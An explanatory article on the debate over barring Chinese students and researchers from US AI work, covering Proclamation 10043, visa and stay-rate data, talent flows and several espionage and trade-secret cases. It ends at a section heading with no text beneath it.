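# The debate over barring Chinese students and researchers from US AI work

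## Which Chinese students and researchers does the US keep out?

Since June 2020 the United States has refused student and exchange visas to some Chinese citizens because of the universities, employers or funders on their record. It does so under Proclamation 10043, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 May 2020 and his successor, Joe Biden, kept. The proclamation applies to graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between its civilian and military sectors. China has long been one of the largest sources of foreign students in the US, with about 277,000 there in May 2025, according to *US to ‘Aggressively Revoke’ Visas Held by Chinese Students* (Ambrose, 2025).

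Some politicians and analysts want the US to bar every Chinese student in a technical field, or Chinese staff at frontier labs. These labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Supporters of these bars fear that students or employees will pass research to the Chinese government, willingly or under pressure. Opponents answer that the American lead in AI depends partly on Chinese researchers, most of whom stay in the country after a US doctorate. Current rules are narrower than either proposal, and the US government has never published the criteria it uses to apply them.

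### How Proclamation 10043 works

The order covers only F visas, which are for students, and J visas, which are for exchange visitors, including visiting researchers. It exempts people coming for undergraduate study.

The next test is whether the applicant has ties to a Chinese entity that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020), published by the Executive Office of the President, lists four such ties: receiving funding from the entity, working for it, studying at it, and doing research at it or on its behalf. Past work, study and research count as much as present ties, with no time limit, so an old bachelor's degree can be enough.

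The officer then considers the applicant's field. Applicants are exempt if their field involves information that "would not contribute" to the strategy, and the Secretaries of State and Homeland Security decide which fields qualify. The order also exempts permanent residents, spouses of citizens and of permanent residents, members of the US armed forces and their families, and anyone whose entry would, in officials' judgment, be in the national interest.

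None of this requires evidence that the applicant has done, or plans to do, anything wrong. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, obtained a refusal sheet on which an officer wrote that the consulate could not issue the visa "because of attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology".

The order also directs the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the US. According to Law and Border, an immigration lawyer's website, revocation does not by itself end a student's lawful status, but a student who then leaves cannot return without a new visa. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* adds that a person with a revoked visa may be deportable. A trip home can be risky even without a revocation. KTVZ's *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students* describes a doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University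 who went to China in his fourth year to see his family and renew his visa, and was still there a year and a half later.

### Terms without definitions

The order names no university or field, and it does not explain what an entity must do to "implement" or "support" the military-civil fusion strategy. It defines that strategy unusually, as Chinese action to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) found that this definition differs in substance from those of other US agencies. The Defense Department's definition consists of six efforts, such as building military requirements into civilian infrastructure, and leaves out technology transfer from abroad. The State Department's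 definition covers any technology accessible to anyone under Chinese jurisdiction, and it is hard to think of a Chinese university that would fall outside it.

Officials have a reason to keep their lists private, since a public list would show Beijing which affiliations to avoid or conceal. But the secrecy means that applicants cannot know in advance whether the order covers them, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether officers apply it consistently. The Association of American Universities and 40 other associations asked the State Department for a briefing after reports that officers were applying the order very broadly.

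A State Department fact sheet lists AI among the covered fields, along with semiconductors, quantum computing and big data, as Law and Border notes.

### How many people the order blocks

Any estimate depends on which universities the government has in mind, and Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET had to make an informed guess, choosing 11. Seven are the Seven Sons of National Defence, which include Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises these seven, which have long-standing ties to the defence industry. The other four are Sichuan University, Tianjin University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. By December 2020, all 11 were on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.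 The researchers also assumed that the order covered all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), because Chinese lists of military-civil fusion technologies are so broad.

Their main source was the employment reports in which Chinese universities describe what their graduates do next. Of 86,109 people who graduated from the 11 universities in 2019, 8,779 went abroad for further study, and the researchers estimated that 2,847 of them went to the US. This estimate is uncertain because four of the universities did not report how many students chose the US. For those four, the researchers used the average share at the other seven, 32 percent, which added 1,353 students, nearly half the total.

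In 2017, the US National Science Foundation's Survey of Earned Doctorates recorded 5,624 Chinese citizens who had taken a first degree in China and then finished a US doctorate. Of these, 546, or 10 percent, came from the 11 universities. Because 95 percent of the 546 were in STEM, the exemption for harmless fields would have helped few of them. Zwetsloot and colleagues compared the two sources and inferred that around three-quarters of the students affected by the order are master's students, who generally do less research than doctoral students.

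The figure of 2,847 did not include graduates who had worked or studied elsewhere before applying, former employees of companies with military ties, or holders of Chinese government scholarships. After allowing for these groups, the researchers estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 students were blocked each year. They called this a low-confidence estimate, though it agreed with what unnamed officials had told the *New York Times* and Reuters.

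The number of students blocked is roughly 1 percent of all Chinese students in the US, then about 370,000, which is the comparison officials preferred. But the order blocks new graduate students, mostly in STEM, and the number is 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start US graduate programmes in STEM each year. That share may be somewhat too high, because the count of graduates from the 11 universities includes every subject while the 19,000 includes only STEM. If officials treated Tsinghua or Peking University as part of military-civil fusion, as some have urged, the order would block many more students. Zwetsloot and colleagues take no position on whether the policy works, which they argue can't be judged without further data and a comparison with other policies.

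Actual refusals have been fewer. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by the autumn of 2020, and it refused 1,964 under the order in fiscal year 2021. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, compared these refusals with the 90,301 F-1 and 3,048 J-1 visas that Chinese students received that year, a ratio of about 2 percent. These figures do not disprove the CSET estimate, which includes people who never apply because they expect a refusal. Such people may be the majority of those it counts. The pandemic was also still disrupting travel and consular work in 2021.

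Later figures are harder to use, because the State Department stopped reporting Proclamation 10043 separately. Its *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* for fiscal 2022 has a single line for all presidential orders that suspend entry, with 1,764 findings against applicants for temporary visas. The number fell to 1,209 in fiscal 2023 and 1,102 in fiscal 2024. If every refusal under Proclamation 10043 goes into that line, these totals are upper limits on refusals under the proclamation. The decline could mean that officers have become more lenient or that graduates of the 11 universities have given up applying, but the tables don't show which. They also leave out students whose applications are still in security checks when the term begins.

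### From Biden to late 2026

The order stands until a president ends it, and Biden did not. In August 2021 his Secretary of State passed the power to grant national-interest exemptions to the official in charge of consular affairs, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's notice *Delegation of Authority Under PP 10043* (2021). In an August 2024 update to *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021), Boston University told students that the order remained in effect, that many of its Chinese students were still getting visas, and that a few graduate students had reported refusals under the order.

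On 28 May 2025, Trump's second administration announced a much broader policy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, as Ambrose reported, that the US would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, singling out those with ties to the Communist Party and those in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of all future visa applications from China and Hong Kong. The next day, State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce declined to give examples of critical fields.

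Guerra (2025), in *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?*, estimated how many students the policy could affect under different readings of its undefined terms. If "critical" meant subjects with obvious military uses, such as missile design or cryptography, the policy might affect between several hundred and 2,000 graduate students. If it meant all 18 technology areas on a White House list that includes AI, the number would pass 100,000. Party connections would add more, since Guerra assumed that 15 to 20 percent of Chinese students have a parent in the party. Overall, he put the number at risk above 150,000, more than half of the roughly 283,000 Chinese and Hong Kong students then in the country. These are rough calculations from enrolment totals, but they show that Rubio's wording could apply well beyond the 2020 order.

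Three months later Trump publicly took the opposite position, saying the US would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled, but his statement did not repeal anything. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces visa revocations for Chinese students* lists Rubio's announcement as a final agency directive, in effect from the day he made it, but gives no count of the visas revoked. The Congressional Research Service puts revocations under the Trump administration at over 100,000 across all nationalities, a total that does not show how many Chinese students lost visas.

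The administration then tried to shorten the stays of foreign students of every nationality. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that replaced admission for the full length of a course with fixed periods, as The Express Tribune's *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026) reported. Students would have had to apply for an extension after four years, though a US doctorate usually takes five or six. Judge Dennis Saylor suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down on 16 November 2026 as arbitrary and capricious, as the overseas-Chinese news site 中国侨网 reported in *特朗普拟限缩国际学生与记者签证期限 联邦法官裁定驳回* (2026). The government has appealed.

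As of early December 2026, Proclamation 10043 is still the main rule that keeps Chinese graduate students and researchers out of the US because of their background. Rubio's directive is an additional restriction with no public criteria. Fewer Chinese students are also arriving. The State Department issued 46 percent fewer F-1 visas to Chinese applicants in May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to a think-tank study cited in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). That comparison spans eight years and a pandemic, so it cannot isolate the effect of the 2025 policy.

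### Institutions, fields and jobs

The public debate often conflates three proposals that would keep out quite different people. Proclamation 10043 follows one of them, screening applicants by past institution. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Harbin Institute of Technology who applies for a US doctorate in machine learning will probably be refused a visa. The order does not affect a Chinese applicant to the same programme who has a first degree from an American university and no tie to a suspect organisation.

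A bar on Chinese nationals in whole fields would stop both. US law already has a rule like this for Iranians. It denies visas to those who come to study for certain energy-related work, and consular officers applied it to 80 temporary-visa applications in fiscal 2024. Rubio's phrase about critical fields suggests a similar approach to China, but it is not a ban. The Stop CCP VISAs Act, which House Republicans introduced in March 2025, according to Fox News, would go further and deny student visas to Chinese citizens whatever their subject. It has not become law.

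Barring Chinese nationals from jobs at frontier labs is a separate issue, because student visa rules barely affect those jobs. Companies usually hire foreign researchers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, and Zwetsloot and colleagues found that Proclamation 10043 appears to apply only to F and J visas. The main exception is recent graduates who work temporarily on their F visas. The closest precedent for a job bar is a 2024 law in which Congress restricted Chinese citizens from working at the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, unless they obtain a waiver. Senior Republican senators want to extend the restriction to all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Frontier labs are private companies, but the government has begun to address nationality there too, with a June 2026 order on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models.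 Many of the Chinese scientists a job bar would target are already permanent residents and need no visa, so the bar would have to apply to employers.

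## What would US AI lose without Chinese researchers?

Opponents of wider bars argue that the US would lose people it could not easily replace, because Chinese nationals do much of America's AI research, most of them stay, and neither Americans nor other foreigners would fill their places. They add that a bar also scares away people it does not cover, many of whom then work for Chinese labs. There is good evidence that Chinese doctoral graduates stay, but the evidence on whether others would replace them is much weaker, and most of it concerns foreign graduates in general.

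### The Chinese share of American AI

Researchers usually study this question by counting authors at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference, and treating the country of an author's first degree as a rough proxy for nationality. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Among those working at American institutions, 31 percent had a first degree from the US, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from Europe and India.

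The Chinese share has grown since. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that, among those working in the US, the share with a first degree from China was four percentage points higher than in 2022. The conference authors supplied their own career histories, and the roughly 15,000 whom Ma and Yang could not trace may differ from the rest.

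Figures from the companies are patchier. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that seven of the 11 researchers Meta first named for its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China. But The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). That is well below the conference figures, which may be a poor guide to who builds frontier models because NeurIPS authors include many academics.

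Advocates of immigration also point to company founders. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, found that 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes magazine's 2025 list of 50 promising AI start-ups, or 60 percent, had at least one immigrant founder (*Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants*, 2025).

Other published figures range from 42 to 77 percent, mostly because they measure different things. The National Foundation for American Policy (NFAP), which studies immigration, found that 28 of the 43 American companies on the 2023 list, or 65 percent, had an immigrant founder, and that 42 percent had a founder who came to the US as a student. Both numbers appear in Axios' *Immigrants play outsize role in the AI game* (2023). The 77 percent in Brookings' *Trump’s immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* is also NFAP's, but it includes companies founded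 by immigrants' children. Brookings credits Chinese immigrants with eight of 48 top companies, whereas IFP counted eight Chinese founders across 42 companies. CSET's *Most of America’s “Most Promising” AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* reports immigrant founders at 33 of 50 companies on the 2019 list.

These counts are weak evidence about the effects of barring Chinese nationals. Most of the immigrant founders came from countries other than China, and the ones IFP names at OpenAI and Anthropic were born in South Africa, the Soviet Union, Poland and Britain. The counts also don't show what would have happened without the immigrants, since their American partners might have started the same companies. *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson, 2026), which found immigrant founders at 455 of 775 American start-ups worth $1 billion or more, has the same problem.

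### How many stay

Some US politicians want fewer visas for Chinese STEM students, saying that too many graduates go home and work on projects that harm American security. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), a CSET brief, checks how many leave, using a National Science Foundation survey of people with US doctorates. More than 55,000 Chinese citizens earned STEM doctorates in the US between 2000 and 2015. In February 2017, about 90 percent of them still lived in the country, compared with 66 percent of graduates from countries other than China and India.

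Later surveys give slightly lower figures but no steady decline. The foundation's statistics centre, NCSES, put the ten-year stay rate at 81 percent for Chinese citizens who graduated in 2010–12, the source of the often-quoted figure of about 80 percent. The newest data, in NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), put it at 85 percent for those who graduated in 2012–14. The five-year rate fell from 88 to 83 percent between the same two surveys, but it had also been 83 percent for the graduates of 2011–13, according to *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* (Burke, 2021).

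All these rates may be somewhat too high, because graduates who have left the country are less likely to answer an American survey. The rates are also dated, since most of the people they cover enrolled before Proclamation 10043. New graduates' plans provide more recent evidence. In 2018, 79.4 percent of Chinese citizens finishing US doctorates intended to stay, according to NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay*. The share fell to 73.8 percent in 2021 and rose to 79.3 percent in 2024, the year before Rubio threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas.

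Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 Chinese-educated AI researchers in the 2019 sample who had been working in the US. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. The sample is small, and everyone in it had reached the US before the proclamation.

The biggest gap in this evidence is on master's students. CSET estimates that they make up around three-quarters of those affected by Proclamation 10043, but the stay rates above are for doctoral graduates. *Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026) compares the number of foreign STEM graduates still in the US with the number of degrees awarded. After eight years, 60 to 65 percent of doctoral graduates of all nationalities remained, compared with about 38 percent of graduates across all degree levels. The average master's student is therefore probably a much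 smaller long-term loss than the average doctoral student.

CSET took the proclamation to cover 11 universities, whose graduates earned 546 US doctorates in 2017. If 85 percent of such a group would have stayed for ten years, the US would lose about 460 long-term researchers a year by barring only these graduates. At the same rate, it would lose roughly 4,500 a year by barring all Chinese citizens in science and engineering, about 5,300 of whom earned doctorates each year in 2017–19. Only some of these people work on AI; computer science and mathematics together account for 15 percent of the foreign doctorates in the NCSES data.

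### Who would take their places

The US would suffer those losses in full only if nobody replaced the missing researchers. Clemens and colleagues, two of whom work at IFP, make the most detailed attempt to test whether others would replace them, though their paper covers all foreign STEM graduates and doesn't estimate the effects for China or AI separately. They ask what would happen if the number of these graduates entering the American workforce fell by a third, which they expect to result from three changes: fixed-length student stays, an H-1B system that favours senior workers, and the end of Optional Practical Training, which lets STEM graduates work for up to three years on a student visa.

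Clemens and colleagues start from the high-skill STEM workforce in 2023, when 18.7 percent of it was foreign-born workers with American degrees. Losing a third of those workers would shrink that workforce by 6.2 percent, and the number of its workers with doctorates by 11.5 percent. The 6.2 percent equals about 0.29 percent of the whole American labour force. An earlier study of US cities had found that each additional percentage point of foreign STEM workers in the labour force raised annual productivity growth by 0.27 to 0.54 points. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.08 to 0.16 points of growth a year. After a decade, the economy would be $240 billion to $481 billion a year smaller.

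The dollar figures deserve little weight. The assumed one-third cut draws support from surveys of 1,039 current and 611 prospective students, reached through scientific societies and recruitment platforms. Neither group was a random sample, and people often do not do what they say they will in surveys. The calculation also applies the full 6.2 percent shortfall to every year of the first decade, although it would take decades of smaller graduating classes to produce a shortfall that large.

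The paper's evidence on replacement is more useful. After 2008 the US let foreign STEM graduates of American universities work for longer on student visas, and by 2019 the number doing so had risen sixfold. If they had been competing with foreign-trained workers for a fixed number of jobs and visas, fewer foreign-trained workers should have arrived, but there was little sign of this. Clemens and colleagues infer that foreign-trained workers would not automatically fill the gap if the foreign graduates disappeared, though they call this evidence indirect.

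Clemens and colleagues review research on whether foreign students displace Americans, and most of it finds no such effect nationally. The exception is the most selective universities, where places are limited. They set that exception aside because it has little bearing on the national total. It matters more for AI, because a leading machine-learning group takes only a few doctoral students a year and would probably give a barred Chinese applicant's place to someone else. The US would then lose the difference in ability between the two applicants, which could still be large, since the university had preferred the Chinese applicant.

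Two studies help to estimate how much US research depends on foreign doctoral students. Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus (2012) and Gaulé and Piacentini (2013), the second of which looked at Chinese students, used changes in foreign doctoral enrolment that had causes outside the US. They found that American departments produced more research when more foreign students came. That would be unlikely if departments could replace these students with equally good candidates, but both studies predate the AI boom.

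Other countries could supply some replacements. Surveys suggest that about 60 percent of highly trained STEM workers abroad would consider moving to the US, while about 10 percent would consider China (Zwetsloot 2021). India is the obvious source, and 86 percent of Indians who earn US doctorates are still in the country five years later. But Indians earned 2,649 US doctorates in 2024 and Chinese citizens earned 6,756, so India would have to send about three and a half times as many students as it does now to make up for a complete bar. The US is also making it harder to hire from any country. The Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, as Stan reported.

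### People the rules do not name

Burke, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, criticised Proclamation 10043 itself. He objected that officers judge applicants by their university instead of individually, and noted that nearly all major Chinese universities, if not all, have some part in military-civil fusion. He also warned that the order's vagueness could deter students it does not cover and make American departments hesitate to admit them. He found considerable uncertainty in Chinese sources about the order's scope, but did not measure how many people it deterred. Damien Ma, writing in the Washington Post in November 2026, also wanted the order revoked.

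IFP and CSET have mostly argued against restrictions other than the proclamation. IFP's founder count and the paper by Clemens and colleagues defend skilled immigration in general and do not mention the proclamation. At CSET, Corrigan and colleagues rejected the case for cutting visas for Chinese STEM students, calling fears of a "reverse brain drain" largely unfounded for doctoral graduates. An older CSET report on 2,000 people with AI doctorates urged the government to address real security concerns while avoiding broad restrictions. CSET's brief on the proclamation took no position on whether the policy works.

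Chinese enrolment has fallen by about a quarter since CSET made its estimate. The pandemic and better opportunities in China account for some of that. The number of AI scholars of all nationalities who move to the US has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026), and a rule aimed at China cannot explain a fall that size on its own. Chinese citizens earned about 9 percent more US doctorates in 2024 than in 2018, but most of the 2024 graduates had started before the proclamation.

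In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reported that Chinese academics are leaving the country in growing numbers, for reasons that include uncertain funding and scrutiny of China.

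### What China gains

More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US. By Ma and Yang's count, China's share of these researchers rose from 27 percent in 2022 to 41 percent in 2025, while the US share fell from 46 to 34 percent. Over the same period, the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 to 69 percent.

Ma attributes the change to tighter American visa rules and to the "formidable" AI industry China has built around companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). His data cannot separate the two causes, so they don't show how many of these researchers would have come to the US under looser rules.

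A widely repeated figure from the same research shows that China attracts very few Americans, but it does not appear to measure how many Chinese researchers return home. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) traced the ratio to the NeurIPS data, which record where people studied and where they work. The ratio therefore appears to compare Chinese-educated researchers living in the US with American-educated ones living in China, not the number who moved in a year. On that reading, a Chinese researcher who took a US doctorate and went home counts as a Chinese researcher working in China, not as the "one" in the ratio.

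Supporters of a ban worry most about those returnees, who take American training with them even if they steal nothing. The ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who left for China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Yang Zhilin, who has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and American start-ups now build products on its Kimi models. A ban in the 2010s might have kept Yang from training in the US, but if it had applied to the whole sample, the US would also have lost the 87 who stayed.

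China's labs also depend less on American training than they once did. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao 2026) describes a July 2026 study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. This weakens the case for barring Chinese students, because keeping them out of American universities would not stop China from training similar researchers. It also means that a few thousand students deterred from coming to the US are less likely to transform Chinese AI, although the best of them could still matter a great deal to a single company.

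In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The advice was not aimed at students, but it suggests Beijing believes that China can lose secrets through contact with the US as well as gain them.

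## How strong is the evidence of espionage by students and staff?

There is ample evidence that Chinese companies and the Chinese government want American AI technology and will break rules to get it. There is much less public evidence that Chinese students and employees take it for them. In the best-documented theft from an American AI developer, a judge found too little proof that the thief meant to help the Chinese government. The clearest espionage conviction of someone who came to the US as a Chinese student did not involve AI.

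### The case for a bar

George Fishman of the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, suggested in *Espionage 101* (2025) keeping out all students and exchange visitors from China, or at least those in STEM and other fields useful to the Chinese military. In an earlier paper, he explained why he doubts that vetting could work. He accepts that many students will do no harm, but he thinks enough of them will, and that officials lack the staff and information to check each one properly. Chinese intelligence officers also approach many students only after they reach the US or return home, so an applicant could pass every check honestly and start spying a year later.

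This argument can hold even if most Chinese students are loyal, and it identifies a real gap in Proclamation 10043, which covers only an applicant's past. But it depends on how many students Chinese intelligence recruits, and Fishman gives no figure for that. He cites Justice Department testimony that China was involved in more than 90 percent of the department's cases of economic espionage for a state between 2011 and 2018, and in more than two-thirds of its trade-secret cases. These figures cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring. They show that China is the main foreign beneficiary of such theft, but not what fraction of Chinese students or employees commit it.

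In March 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked six universities for details of their Chinese students and called the student visa system "a Trojan horse for Beijing". At a committee hearing on 25 June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment. Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that other witnesses and some lawmakers objected to measures aimed at students and researchers of Chinese descent in general. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," said John Yang, who heads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice.

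Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning about AI companies on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said frontier labs would now be an obvious target for China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind and described Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports calls for more counterintelligence and, from Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan, for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, but none of the witnesses it quotes asked Congress to bar Chinese nationals.

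Arguments for a bar often merge four problems. A person may spy on a government's orders, steal to make money, hand over secrets because officials threaten them or their family, or go home with skills learned legally in the US. The evidence for each problem is different, and so is how much a bar would help.

### Coercion

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In *Escalating Science and Tech Rivalry, State Department Announces Plans* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, cites a legal duty of this kind as one reason to scrutinise Chinese students. Article 7 does not specify whether the duty applies to citizens abroad. Another article of the law requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights, but a citizen who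 refused a request could hardly count on a Chinese court to enforce those rights.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law makes it plausible that officials could press any Chinese citizen to spy. But it applies to all citizens regardless of occupation, so it doesn't show how many people officials approach. Chinese agencies could also pressure people before the law existed.

State scholarships give officials a more specific hold over students. Fishman cites staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created, who reported that Chinese government programmes pay for STEM study abroad on condition that the student returns at once and works in China for several years. A student who breaks such an agreement may owe money or leave guarantors at home in trouble. But many Chinese doctoral graduates stay in the US, so either few of them have these obligations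 or few keep them.

Relatives in China are harder to protect. In 2024 Amnesty International interviewed 32 Chinese and Hong Kong students in Europe and North America, and several said that officials had threatened or harassed their families because of the students' political activity abroad. The interviews were not about technology, but a government that can threaten relatives over a student's protest could also threaten them to get code from the student's employer. FDD also cites a May 2025 investigation by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, which reported that probable Chinese agents had asked Chinese students for information about research.

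No prosecutor has publicly proved that Chinese officials used threats to make an employee of an American AI company steal its secrets. Victims of such threats have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that such coercion doesn't happen.

### Theft for private gain

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding became involved with one Chinese technology company, which offered to make him chief technology officer, and then founded another, Zhisuan, to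 train large AI models. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left Google.

The government first charged Ding in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 it added seven counts of economic espionage, which carry longer sentences and require proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Its evidence included his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 after three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported.

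On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, throwing out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and upholding the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The Wire China noted in its account of the trial that prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody.

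On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller 2026) reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reported a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing, but in October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

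Ding's case supports part of the argument for barring Chinese staff from US AI work. A Chinese employee with authorised access took valuable AI secrets and planned to use them in China. That harms Google and may harm the US, whether or not an official asked for the secrets. A company in China might also later share them with the military. But the case is poor evidence of a state plot, and advocates who cited it before August were relying on a verdict that has since changed. One of them was the former CIA officer whose Senate testimony appeared in Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*.

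US citizens also commit this kind of theft. Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who holds both American and Chinese citizenship, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. No visa rule could have removed him, and a bar on Chinese nationals would have done so only if it treated some American citizens as foreigners.

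### Spying for a government

Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago on a student visa in 2013 to study electrical engineering. He secretly worked for China's Ministry of State Security, which had him buy background reports on American scientists and engineers it might recruit, some of whom worked for defence contractors. He later joined the US Army Reserve. A jury convicted him in September 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison. This is close to what Fishman fears. Ji was useful to the ministry because he was inside the US, and he did not need access to a laboratory.

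FDD cites two other incidents involving Chinese students, neither related to AI. In January 2024 Fengyun Shi, a graduate student, flew a drone over the Newport News shipyard in Virginia, which builds the US Navy's aircraft carriers. He pleaded guilty to illegally photographing naval installations and received six months in prison. In August 2023 five students at the University of Michigan turned up at night near Camp Grayling, a military site where Taiwanese troops were training. Prosecutors accused them of lying to investigators and destroying records, but not of espionage. After listing these incidents, FDD warned the government against targeting students who pose no clear danger and contribute to American AI.

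The most serious recent case inside a frontier lab involved a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, not a Chinese national. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper on the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is charged with intercepting conversations with an electronic device, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the criminal complaint does not explain what Alfozan wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or taken source code.

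Alfozan had degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, and had spent five years at Meta, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). A lab that watched only its Chinese staff would have had no reason to look at him. The charge is unproved, and prosecutors have not accused him of working for Saudi Arabia or anyone else.

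In November 2026 the press reported allegations that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, through a personal relationship. China denied the allegations, and Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets had leaked. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang cautioned in CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) that an attempted intelligence operation is not proof of stolen technology, and that nothing public yet justified a particular change in policy. Even if the allegations are true, Huang is an American citizen who was approached from outside his company, and a ban on Chinese employees would do little to prevent such an approach.

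### Lawful return with know-how

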